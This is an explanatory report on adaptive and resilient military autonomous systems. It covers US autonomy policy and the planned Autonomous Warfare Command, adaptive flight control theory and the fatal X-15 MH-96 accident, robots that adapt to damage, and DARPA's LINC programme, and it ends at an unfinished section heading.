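# Adaptive Robots and Resilient Autonomous Systems in National Security: Prospects and Safety Questions

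## What adaptive and resilient machines are, and what armed forces want from them

An adaptive system is a machine that changes its behaviour after deployment in response to damage, its surroundings or new data. Resilience is the ability to keep or recover useful function after damage, jamming or the loss of parts or team members. The two usually go together, since an aircraft that has lost half its rudder has to fly differently to stay in the air. Military examples include flight-control software that compensates for a broken control surface, drones that steer by camera when an enemy jams satellite navigation, and groups of robots that share out the work of one that has crashed. Some of these machines carry weapons, and many carry cargo, cameras or wounded people.

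Interest in adaptive and resilient machines has grown quickly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Cheap drones became an everyday weapon in that war and were routinely jammed. The Pentagon now plans a military command for such machines.

### Adaptation at three speeds

Engineers who build self-adapting software describe it as a loop with four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The software collects sensor readings, compares them with its predictions, works out a change and applies it, using stored knowledge about the machine and its surroundings at every step. In their seminar report *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola (2024) saw uses for machine learning in every part of the loop. The military cases differ mostly in how long one pass through the loop takes and whether a person is involved.

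The fastest adaptations take seconds or less and happen inside a controller, the software that converts a desired movement into commands for motors and control surfaces. If an aileron jams, the aircraft rolls less than the controller's internal model predicts for a given command. The controller detects the difference, adjusts its settings, and commands a larger movement or uses a different surface. This happens too quickly for a human to take part, and a pilot on the ground may notice only that the aircraft feels sluggish.

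A team of machines adapts over minutes by dividing its work differently, and the individual machines need not change. Each member reports its position, remaining power and current job. When one stops reporting, planning software gives its job to another, and a person may approve the new plan or merely see it on a screen. Large teams of this kind are called swarms. Their machines coordinate with one another, and people command them as a group.

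The slowest kind of adaptation takes place between missions. People collect recordings from the last sortie, label what the software got wrong, retrain it and load the new version. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, West, Keene and colleagues argue that this kind offers the practical opportunity. They want updates ideally within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation, and they call adaptation during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology. That seems fair for tactics, but it hardly applies to flight controllers, which do adjust in the air, though only within one narrow job.

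In mid-2022, Russian troops were using new camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer programmers retrained the model on new pictures, and within days a software patch let the drones find Russian positions again. Technicians can adapt hardware as quickly. When jamming cut the radio links of a unit of robotic vehicles in a NATO exercise, technicians spent the night fitting radios that used other frequencies and an optical data link.

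West and colleagues also describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes, neither of which was in its training data. They predict that retraining the system overnight would have made the trick fail on later days, but they report no result for a second day. They are uneasy about the Ukrainian repair, even though it worked, because units that patch their own software can end up with incompatible versions whose quality nobody has checked.

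### Resilience, reliability, robustness, controllability

Manufacturers and officials use these four words almost interchangeably, which hides a conflict between them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, defines three of them. Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's actions and their consequences, and to take corrective action. The memorandum also defines steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives.

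It does not define resilience. In the research literature, Burton and colleagues describe resilience broadly as a system's ability to absorb disturbances and unexpected events while keeping its essential properties.

A drone that photographs a stretch of road every morning is reliable if it comes back with the photographs each time, in the weather its makers designed it for. It is robust if it also does so in a dust storm they never considered. It is resilient if it loses a motor but still flies a shorter route and returns with half the pictures. It is controllable if somebody can see where it is and call it back.

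If the drone loses its connection to its operator, which engineers call a lost link, nobody can monitor or correct it. Its designers can program it to enter a fail-safe state, a condition such as landing or returning that a machine enters when it detects a fault, but then an enemy with a jammer can end the mission at will. If they program it to carry on instead, it is resilient but not controllable in the White House's sense while the jamming lasts. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable all at once, which is difficult for a jammed machine to meet.

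Resilience is also the hardest of the four to measure. Participants in the seminar that Burton and colleagues organised proposed borrowing measures from control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves. One is settling time, which is how long a property takes to return to its proper range and stay there after a disturbance. Another is overshoot, which is how far the correction swings past the target. If a gust tips a drone over, settling time is the number of seconds until it flies steadily level again, and overshoot is the number of degrees it rolls too far the other way. The participants concluded that researchers had not yet agreed on definitions or formal metrics, so resilience has no standard measure comparable to the failure rate that can be given for reliability.

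West and colleagues also note that a resilient unit recovers and returns to the fight, but may fail in the same way again if it returns unchanged. They distinguish adaptability from flexibility, which is the ability to switch among predefined roles. A vehicle that swaps its cargo bed for a sensor mast is flexible, but they would call it adaptive only if a change in the enemy or the surroundings prompted the swap.

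### Who selects the target

For weapons, US policy turns on a narrower matter than adaptation, namely who picks the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which usually goes by its number, Directive 3000.09, has three levels. (NSPM-11 ordered an update of it.)

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank candidates on its own and steer itself through the final approach. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until an operator finds a target and then dive on it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Switchblade's guidance could pursue the chosen target even after the data link failed, but a human did most of the flying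 and gave up control only for the final dive.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Weapons had this capability before the debate about it began. The Israeli Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy radar transmitters without a human choosing the specific radar.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system falls between these. It selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it. The Department of Defense treats it as a type of autonomous weapon, which people often overlook in public debate. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones in these terms, with an operator "on the loop".

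The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" come from academic discussion. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until the person acts, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous level. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, which is closest to operator supervision. In a 2023 interview, as Just Security recounts, Anduril's chief executive said that the Altius operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the human back in the loop. The level therefore depends on settings and standing orders as much as on engineering, and a change in the settings or orders could move the same aircraft up a level without outsiders being able to see it.

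The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, and not a general class such as every tank of one model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation. If they may, they are doing something close to selecting targets, under an approval that a commander gave for a situation that no longer exists. The more a weapon can adapt after launch, the more often such cases will arise.

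### What the machines are for

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are, so much of the work that armed forces have in mind falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists casualty evacuation, logistics, minelaying and mine clearing among the jobs that uncrewed machines already do in Ukraine, alongside reconnaissance and strikes. Carrying a wounded soldier or a load of water down a road under fire, for example, is an appealing job to give a machine because it is dangerous for a human driver and consists mostly of driving.

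The US Army has its own list, in implementing guidance of 1 October 2026 that the National Law Review summarises. By the fiscal year 2028 it wants to speed into service:

- watercraft for resupply
- breaching systems, which open a path through mines and other obstacles
- reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition
- teams of crewed and uncrewed machines
- combat vehicles
- autonomous fires, meaning artillery and missiles

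Navies want machines that can listen for submarines far longer than a crew can stay alert. An analyst whom Breaking Defense interviewed about the 2023 directive named a submarine-hunting drone among the systems whose risks and defensive value differ enough that reviewers would need to judge each one separately. Air defence, by contrast, involves long quiet periods followed by a few seconds when many missiles arrive together. Air forces also want uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters and take the more dangerous positions.

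Most of these uses are not weapons, but the distinction is not always clear. A reconnaissance drone that finds a gun position for artillery to strike does not harm anyone directly, but an error in its software can still kill the wrong people.

### Why so little supervision

The simplest argument for uncrewed machines is that they keep crews out of danger. On the night of 2 April 2026 the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran, and by CSIS's account the effort to rescue the two people aboard involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. An aircraft with no one aboard has no crew to lose or rescue. But this requires only remote control, and a person can supervise a remotely piloted aircraft as attentively as any other.

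Jamming makes remote control inadequate. Nearly all of today's uncrewed machines depend on a continuous link to an operator, who flies, navigates, identifies the target and fires. An enemy can jam the link, and hills or distance can also break it. According to CSIS, most such machines then fall out of the sky or drift off course. A machine that has to be useful without the link must do some of the operator's work itself.

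Armed forces also have too few operators. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot watches through its camera, takes three to six people. The team includes a pilot, an operator who follows the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. At that rate, a hundred simultaneous strikes would occupy several hundred people, so the force can still be expensive even if its aircraft are cheap.

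The last reason is reaction time. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine foresees a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It says the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. These accounts can both be true, because the official described present practice and the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas but leaves the ethical guidelines to others.

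Advocates tend to combine these four reasons, but they support different kinds of autonomy. A shortage of operators is a reason to build machines that need less attention, with the communications link intact and a human still able to refuse. Jamming is a reason to build machines that can navigate home or finish a survey alone, but letting them choose targets alone needs a separate justification. Only reaction time bears directly on the decision to fire. It is a strongest reason in air defence, where the targets are usually missiles and the alternative is to be hit, but a weak reason to let a ground robot make any decisions in a village.

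### The present scale

CSIS estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, or nearly 24 drones for every missile. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties. Most drones still have a pilot, so these figures are of little use for judging how much autonomy is in use.

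American spending plans have moved faster than American practice. Late in 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to succeed Replicator, an earlier drone-buying initiative, and gave it a budget of $225 million. CSIS reports that for fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much, though a request is not money in hand.

The department's organisation has changed almost as quickly. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, meaning one subordinate to an existing command. Around the start of July he ordered the creation of an office to manage uncrewed systems across the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). That office took over the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for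 autonomous warfare* (2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, a bigger organisation than he had promised in April. The US military currently has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a specific task. The newest, Space Command, dates from 2019. Two weeks after the announcement, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each armed service will set up a component of the new command.

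The command does not exist yet. Project Agincourt is a one-year effort to build it. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs. Vincent (2026) obtained their 30 November memorandum and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser plan to confer with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December 2026 and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. They aim for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

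Sources disagree about how much of this requires action by Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires statutory authorisation. The National Law Review holds that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It adds that the commander needs Senate confirmation and that the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Under the memorandum, if Congress passes no law, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a rival proposal for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests.

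### The machine that was tested

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter of 19 October in which Owen West and Strasiser wrote that their goal was "a system built to adapt at scale", not any particular drone. The Pentagon would use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which machines to buy in quantity and which to drop.

Traditionally, engineers freeze a weapon's design, testers try it under realistic conditions, and the results apply to the copies that factories build because nothing important has changed. Directive 3000.09 makes some allowance for software that changes. Any change after the initial operational tests must be tested appropriately to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. If a change gives the system a new operating state, testers may have to examine its behaviour in that state, and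 if a change affects how the system moves between states, they may have to repeat the operational test of the whole system. But the directive also calls for tests to confirm that a system's autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data.

It is unclear how both demands can be met in the 24 to 48 hours that West and colleagues want for an update. A recognition model that has just learned a new camouflage pattern may have become worse at telling a tractor from a troop carrier, and the only way to find out is to rerun the old tests.

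Retraining between missions at least leaves time to run tests. A swarm that reassigns its tasks in flight leaves no such time, and it has too many possible arrangements to test in advance. A controller that adjusts itself in the air puts each change into use immediately. Burton and colleagues observe that in systems meant for open-ended surroundings, responsibility for preserving a given property shifts mostly from the engineers at design time to the machine at run time. Testers can still examine the rule by which a machine adapts and the limits within which it may do so, but not every machine that the rule might produce. A drone that has spent ten minutes compensating for a torn wing, possibly while carrying a weapon, is flying on settings that nobody has tested.

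## Aircraft and robots that adjust to damage

Since the 1950s, engineers working on adaptive control have tried to prove in advance where a controller that changes its own settings will end up. They began with aircraft because air is dense near the ground and very thin at the top of a fast aircraft's climb, so the same movement of a control surface can move the aircraft violently at one height and barely at another. Damage also changes what a control surface can do, but more suddenly. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace seven decades of the field in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*.

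### Half an aileron

Take an aircraft that can only roll. Let y be its roll rate in degrees per second, r the rate the pilot asks for, and u the command that goes to the aileron. The air slows the roll and the aileron drives it:

dy/dt = −3y + b·u

The number b measures how strongly the aileron acts, and on the healthy aircraft it is 3. The designer also writes down a reference model, an idealised aircraft that exists only in software and responds exactly as the pilot would like. Its roll rate is m:

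dm/dt = −3m + 3r

The controller multiplies the pilot's request r by an adjustable parameter θ (theta), so u = θ·r. When b = 3 and θ = 1, the real aircraft and the model behave identically.

Now half the aileron breaks off while the aircraft is rolling at a steady 10 degrees per second, and b drops to 1.5. No sensor reports the break. But the controller does measure the tracking error, e = y − m, which is the difference between the real roll rate and the model's. The aircraft starts to slow towards 5 degrees per second, the model carries on at 10, and e becomes negative. The update rule then changes the parameter:

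dθ/dt = −γ·e·r

Here γ (gamma) is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast θ changes. With e negative and r positive, θ keeps rising for as long as the aircraft lags behind the model. If γ is 0.02, the roll rate falls to a minimum of about 6.5 degrees per second after 0.6 seconds. After three seconds it is about 0.1 degrees per second short of 10, and θ has reached 2. The controller now sends twice the command to a surface that is half as effective, without having identified the broken aileron.

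The rule multiplies the error by the pilot's command, so θ does not change while the command is zero. If an aircraft loses half an aileron in level flight, θ will still be wrong when the pilot next rolls, perhaps to avoid something.

What can the designer promise about those three seconds? The usual method comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. One looks for a quantity, rather like stored energy, that can only fall. For the damaged aircraft it is

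V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)·(θ − 2)²

The first term grows with the tracking error and the second with the distance of θ from its correct value. Substituting the equations above cancels the other terms and leaves dV/dt = −3e², so V never increases. V is 37.5 when the aileron breaks, so e²/2 can never exceed 37.5, and the roll rate can never differ from the model's by more than 8.7 degrees per second. The largest actual difference was 3.5 degrees per second, so the bound is loose, but it holds for the whole period of learning. Multiplying γ by ten tightens the bound to 2.7 degrees per second, which suggests that a designer should make the controller adapt as fast as possible.

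The first adaptive controllers had no proof of stability. In 1958 Whitaker and his co-workers published what became known as the MIT rule, which moves a parameter in whatever direction reduces the error fastest. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that it can become unstable when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Researchers turned to Lyapunov's method in the 1960s. An adaptive aircraft had already crashed by the end of the 1970s, when, according to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), full stability proofs arrived for adaptive controllers that run in discrete time steps, under some ideal conditions.

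### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. It could climb past 350,000 feet before gliding back to land. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, built by Minneapolis Honeywell. Its reference model for roll was the one in the example above. The MH-96 multiplied the difference between the model's rates and the aircraft's rates by a gain, and adapted by changing that gain.

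A higher gain makes the control surfaces move further to correct a given error, so the aircraft follows the model more closely, but too high a gain makes them overcorrect, first one way and then the other. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's MH-96 controller used this overcorrection to set its gain. It raised the gain until the system began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The oscillation starts at a low gain in thick air and at a high gain in thin air, so the controller did not need to measure speed or altitude. It also had no proof of stability. *Regret Analysis* (2025), a paper on the theory of learning controllers, puts "adaptive" in quotation marks when it mentions the X-15, because such controllers tuned their gains by rules of thumb.

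The rules of thumb worked well on most of the aircraft's 65 flights. Technicians replaced half of the tailplane with a distorted half from another aircraft, and later coated one side with half an inch of heat-shielding material. Neither change affected the handling. During re-entry, the MH-96 damped the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s did.

But its corrections also hid information from the pilots, who generally did not notice when an electronic component failed in flight. They were uneasy about losing familiar cues, such as the change in trim that normally confirms the landing gear is down. Without this information, a pilot can fly a deteriorating aircraft without knowing how little margin is left.

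NASA's engineers also knew of a more dangerous weakness. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. A large command could saturate the electronics, holding the signal at its upper limit. The gain changer monitored one band of frequencies for oscillation, and a saturated signal masked activity in that band, so the gain went up when it should have come down. The surfaces began to oscillate, and the oscillation grew until they were moving at full speed and it sustained itself, which engineers call a limit cycle. While it lasts, the surfaces have no capacity left to damp the aircraft's swings or respond to the pilot's commands. On two flights, a pitch command used up all the available control and the pilot briefly lost control in roll.

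Major Michael J. Adams flew the aircraft on 15 November 1967, and *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight to the second. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip pod began to arc, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe, because they did not consider experimental equipment critical to flight. Adams reported malfunction lights for his flight computer and instruments, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft had begun to drift slowly to the right.

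Near the top of the climb, at about 261,000 feet, the pilot was trying to hold a precise attitude using a display with two modes. Barshi and colleagues find evidence that he responded to it as though it were in the other mode. He also switched to manual control of the small steering rockets and apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

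After three turns the X-15 came out of the spin, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later, its MH-96 adaptive control system went into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, killing its pilot, Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

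Accounts differ on what destroyed the aircraft. According to NASA's 1971 report, the limit cycle removed damping, so the motions left over from the spin continued until they overloaded the structure. Barshi and colleagues blame the loads from the oscillating surfaces. In both accounts, the controller's contribution came at the end of a long chain of events. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had called off the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. They also think that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation.

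Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), used a simulation to test whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped with the electrical fault. They modeled the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, fell into a spin and developed a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof, the simulated aircraft recovered.

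Their controller accounts for saturation. The designer knows how far each surface can move, so the software can calculate how much of the tracking error comes from a surface that has reached its stop. It subtracts this part and adapts only to the rest. If the rolling aircraft's aileron is already at full deflection, the controller does not raise θ to correct the resulting error, because a larger command would not move the aileron any further.

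The simulation by Dydek and colleagues shows that the newer design survives a kind of damage that their reconstruction of the MH-96 did not. Their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such controllers is too strong. They chose the 80 percent figure themselves, and an arcing motor that feeds noise into every instrument is a different fault from a weakened tail. The simulation also could not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin and did not include a misread display.

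### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumed that the aileron moves the instant the controller commands it. Suppose it responds with a lag of a tenth of a second that the equations leave out. With γ at 0.02, a command of 10 degrees per second still works, but at 40 degrees per second the roll rate swings back and forth with growing amplitude. The command enters the loop twice, once in the update rule and once in the aileron signal, so a command four times as large multiplies the loop's gain by sixteen. The limit for this damaged aircraft is about 36 degrees per second, so a pilot could fly gently for an hour and then lose control in the first hard roll.

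Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the problem was general. Stability proofs at the time assumed the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the machine's equations. Real machines have unmodelled dynamics, such as actuator lag, bending metal and slow sensors, and no model captures them all at high enough frequencies.

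The problem arises because the update rule multiplies the error by another signal and adds up the products over time. Suppose the error contains a small oscillation, a·sin(ωt), and the other signal contains c·sin(ωt), at the same frequency. Their product is a·c·sin²(ωt), which is never negative and averages a·c/2. Its sum over time is roughly a·c·t/2, which grows without limit. The parameter therefore drifts, and the oscillation in the control command grows with it. At some frequency, the unmodelled lags delay the machine's response by half a cycle, so the correction reinforces the oscillation it was meant to cancel.

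Rohrs and colleagues found that this can start when a command contains an oscillation at certain frequencies, or when a disturbance such as electrical hum enters the measured output. The disturbance can have any frequency, or can even be a constant offset. The measured output usually appears both in the error and in the signal that multiplies it, so the disturbance is multiplied by itself. They considered the disturbance more worrying than the command because filtering cannot easily remove it.

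Their 1983 report of the same title concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In 1985 they limited this conclusion to algorithms as presented in the literature, and added that somebody needed to work out how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the theoretical ones. One possible remedy they discussed is to keep the commands varied enough for the parameters to settle on their true values. They warned that this was no panacea, since it may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. It also suits a damaged aircraft poorly, because the pilot would have to keep shaking it.

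Most later designs changed the update rule. One change, sigma-modification, adds a leak:

dθ/dt = −γ·e·r − σ·θ

The extra term constantly pulls θ back towards zero, so a small persistent error can no longer push it up for ever. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) works through a simple controller without the leak. The controller works well when there is no disturbance, but under a persistent one its parameter estimate keeps climbing and its control effort slowly rises too. However, the leak would make θ settle a little below 2 in the rolling aircraft, and the roll would always be slightly too slow.

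Another change, projection, keeps the parameter θ within limits the designer sets in advance, say 0.5 and 4. The software stops θ when it reaches either limit. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps a one-variable adaptive system bounded, whatever the command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the example Rohrs and colleagues used. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) has a similar result for larger systems in which sensors can measure every state.

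"Bounded" here means only that the error stays below some number, which may be more than the wings can take. The limits on θ also restrict how much damage the controller can compensate for. If the aileron loses 90 percent of its effect, the right value of θ is 10, and a controller that has to stop at 4 will never give the pilot the roll rate he asks for. A designer who widens the limits gets an aircraft that can handle worse damage but whose behaviour is harder to vouch for.

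NASA later tested a neural network that adjusted the flight controls of a modified F-15, the NF-15B. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported on the flights in 2007. Software simulated damage by freezing one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help with roll. Pilots tried to fly in formation with the adaptation on and off. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but in roll it introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and each makes the other worse. The proofs above do not account for the pilot, who was also adapting.

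### Robots that try things

An adaptive flight controller adjusts a few numbers in a predesigned control law. A walking robot that loses a leg may need a completely different gait, which small adjustments to the old one won't produce. Cully and colleagues described the best-known solution in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), a preprint that *Nature* published in 2015. They gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits before it was damaged.

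A computer made the collection in simulation. It generated gaits, sorted them by how much of the time each of the six feet touched the ground, and kept the fastest it found for each combination. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, with a predicted speed for each. Most were slower than the best gait and would have been useless to an intact robot.

When the damaged robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its actual speed. If this gait relies on the broken leg, it might reach only a third of the predicted speed. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then lowers the predictions for similar gaits that also rely on that leg, and leaves distant parts of the map almost unchanged. The next gait tried will probably keep the broken leg in the air. Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching with few trials, chooses each gait by weighing its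 predicted speed against the uncertainty of that prediction. The search stops when no untried gait is predicted to be much faster than the best one so far.

Cully and colleagues tested the method on the walking robot with five kinds of damage, including broken and missing legs, and on a robotic arm with its joints broken in 14 ways. The method found a working behaviour in under two minutes, usually in under 30 seconds, and with fewer than ten trials. When they ran the same optimisation without the map, directly on the robot's many control parameters, it found no working controller.

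*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) identifies the method's basic assumption as the idea that a robot can recover without knowing what broke. This is a considerable advantage for a field robot, which then needs no sensor for each possible fault. But the search guarantees nothing about the trials themselves, and because they are run on a broken machine, the first few are likely to go badly. A six-legged robot on a laboratory floor can stumble and try again, but a quadcopter that tries a bad way of flying may not get a second trial. A robot carrying a wounded soldier should not be experimenting at all.

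*RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), removed the need for trials. It is a learned controller, software whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules, and it has two parts. The first, the base policy, learns to walk in simulation while receiving a short list of numbers that summarises conditions such as the slipperiness of the ground, the load on the robot's back and the strength of its motors. All these quantities are available in the simulator, but a real robot has no instruments to measure most of them.

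The second part, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the list from the robot's recent movements. Under a heavy load, a knee bends further than the same command would otherwise bend it, and on ice a foot slides when it should grip. The network can infer the conditions from such discrepancies in about half a second of joint positions and commands. On the real robot, the networks stay fixed while the estimate is updated several times a second, and the base policy adjusts the robot's gait accordingly.

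Kumar and colleagues trained their controller entirely in simulation and ran it on the A1, a small four-legged robot, without any fine-tuning. The robot walked over rocks, sand, pebbles, long vegetation and stairs. This was an achievement in 2021 because learned controllers that work in simulation often fail on the real machine, a problem known as the simulation-to-reality gap.

Adaptation now takes a fraction of a second instead of seconds, but nothing equivalent to the falling quantity V shows that the robot will stay upright while it adapts. Confidence that it will depends on the training having covered similar conditions. Kumar and colleagues aimed to handle changing ground, changing loads, and wear and tear, which are milder problems than losing a leg. Damage can also exceed the limits of a flight controller with projection, but its designer knows what those limits are, whereas a neural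 network's limits are hard to identify.

Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues later applied the same idea to drones in *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024), where a single controller flew real quadcopters whose masses differed by a factor of 3.7 and coped with off-centre loads. In *LocoFormer* (2025), Liu, Pathak and Agarwal trained one network on many computer-generated bodies. It could then control legged and wheeled robots that were not in its training, and it kept them moving when their weight changed or their motors failed. Its memory is much longer than RMA's and can reach back past a fall. In the hardest cases, the robot falls in its early attempts and does better in later ones. This method handles far more kinds of damage, but falling is part of it, as bad trials were for Cully's robot. That may suit a ground robot that can get up again, but it is a poor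 basis for an aircraft.

### Learning Introspective Control

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is working on this problem through a programme called Learning Introspective Control (LINC), motivated by routine changes to vehicles rather than battle damage. Militaries keep vehicles in service for decades and repeatedly add equipment to them. John-Francis Mergen, the programme's manager, told DARPA (2021) that every such modification changes the safe operating limits in ways the original designers could not have anticipated. Extra armour makes a truck slower to stop and easier to roll over, but its control software is still set for the old weight.

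DARPA's *LINC* aims to develop software that lets machines respond to events nobody predicted when they were designed. It focuses mainly on ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and robots. A Tech Briefs video, *LINCing on the Charles River for AI-Enabled Safety Control Tests*, gives the example of a truck that has a blowout and starts to fishtail. A very skilled driver might regain control, and LINC is meant to provide some of that skill without training on that particular failure. The software can steer the vehicle itself or guide a human operator.

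DARPA has divided the work among several teams. Peraton Labs received $9.3 million to develop the software for ground vehicles, according to *Peraton Labs to help develop artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) describes tests on Army robots at a Sandia vehicle range, using hardware the size of a mobile phone. The article's opening scenario, a world with half as many vehicle accidents, is a hope rather than a test result.

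The boats have produced the most specific figures. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked with two MIT laboratories on uncrewed boats that adapt their control laws as they go. They started with boats 1.5 metres long and moved up to one of 5 metres, as IEN reports in *Boeing Company's FALCON Program Helps Uncrewed Vehicles Adapt in Unpredictable Situations*. The tests included component failures and difficult conditions on the water. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* gives the results:

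| How the boat was controlled | Recovery time compared with manual control | Time in the safe operating zone |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | – | 63% |
| AI-assisted control | 34% shorter | 82% |
| AI-guided control | 61% shorter | 94% |

These improvements are large, but they are measured against a person steering. A non-adaptive autopilot might also hold a small damaged boat steadier than a person could, so the figures do not show how much of the benefit comes from adaptation and how much from automation. Testing the same controller with its learning switched off, as NASA did with the F-15, would show this. Even in the best case, the boat spent 6 percent of the time outside the safe zone, which may mean a wide turn on a river but could mean a collision when a 5-metre boat is alongside a ship.

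Run-time assurance is one way to protect a machine while it learns. A simple, verified monitor takes control from a complex controller before the machine leaves a safe region. Engineers work out the limits of that region for an intact vehicle of a certain weight, so the limits have to be found again after damage. A boat that has lost half its rudder, for example, needs more room to turn, and a monitor that still uses the old turning circle will take control too late.

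## Machine-learned pilots in the X-62A and uncrewed combat aircraft

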